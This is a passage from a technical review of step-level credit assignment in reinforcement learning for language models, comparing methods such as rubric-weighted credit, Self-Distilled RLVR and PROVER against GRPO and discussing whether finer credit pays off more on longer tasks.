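The weight $w_j$ is the share of the criteria citing step $j$ that the attempt passed if its advantage is positive, or failed if its advantage is negative. Dividing the credit this way changes neither its total nor its sign. It also adds very little work, because the judge has already read the attempt to produce the overall reward.

Dividing the credit among steps raised the average score from 53.3 to 55.7 when the judge wrote new criteria during training, but lowered it from 52.7 to 52.0 when the list of criteria was fixed. Each comparison uses the same reward source on both sides, so it tests step-level credit fairly directly. The test is imperfect because the formula also stops long steps from receiving more total credit than short ones.

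*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) needs only one additional pass through the policy. In this pass, the policy is given a verified solution, and the method measures how much this changes the probability of each token in the policy's own response. The answer check still decides whether a response gets positive or negative credit, and the change in probability adjusts how much each token receives. An 8-billion-parameter vision-language model trained this way for 200 steps did better than the same model after 400 steps of GRPO, although GRPO did not have the verified solutions.

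### Whether the benefit grows with length

Zhang conjectures that compute is better used on more rollouts for short reasoning and on finer credit for long tasks. The calculation at the start of this section supports this only when the credit is accurate and takes little compute to estimate. The possible reduction in noise grows with the number of steps, but so does the compute needed to sample at every boundary.

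The evidence on length is mixed. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the reward with four continuations trailed answer-only GRPO at equal tokens by 14.3 points with a 380-token response limit and by 6.6 points with a 768-token limit. The smaller gap at the longer limit is in the direction Zhang predicts, but finer credit did worse at both limits.

The agent tasks involve many turns but little text. With the larger model trained by GRPO, an attempt averages about 1,850 generated tokens on ALFWorld, 760 on WebShop and 290 on SearchQA, based on token counts from Jung and colleagues. These averages are far below the 10,000 tokens or more of a long mathematical solution. For this model, PROVER's gains over GRPO were 4.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points respectively, so the largest gain was on the shortest task. For the smaller model, the largest gain was on ALFWorld. The tasks differ in much more than length,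 and the larger model already succeeded on 94 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with GRPO, which left little room for improvement.
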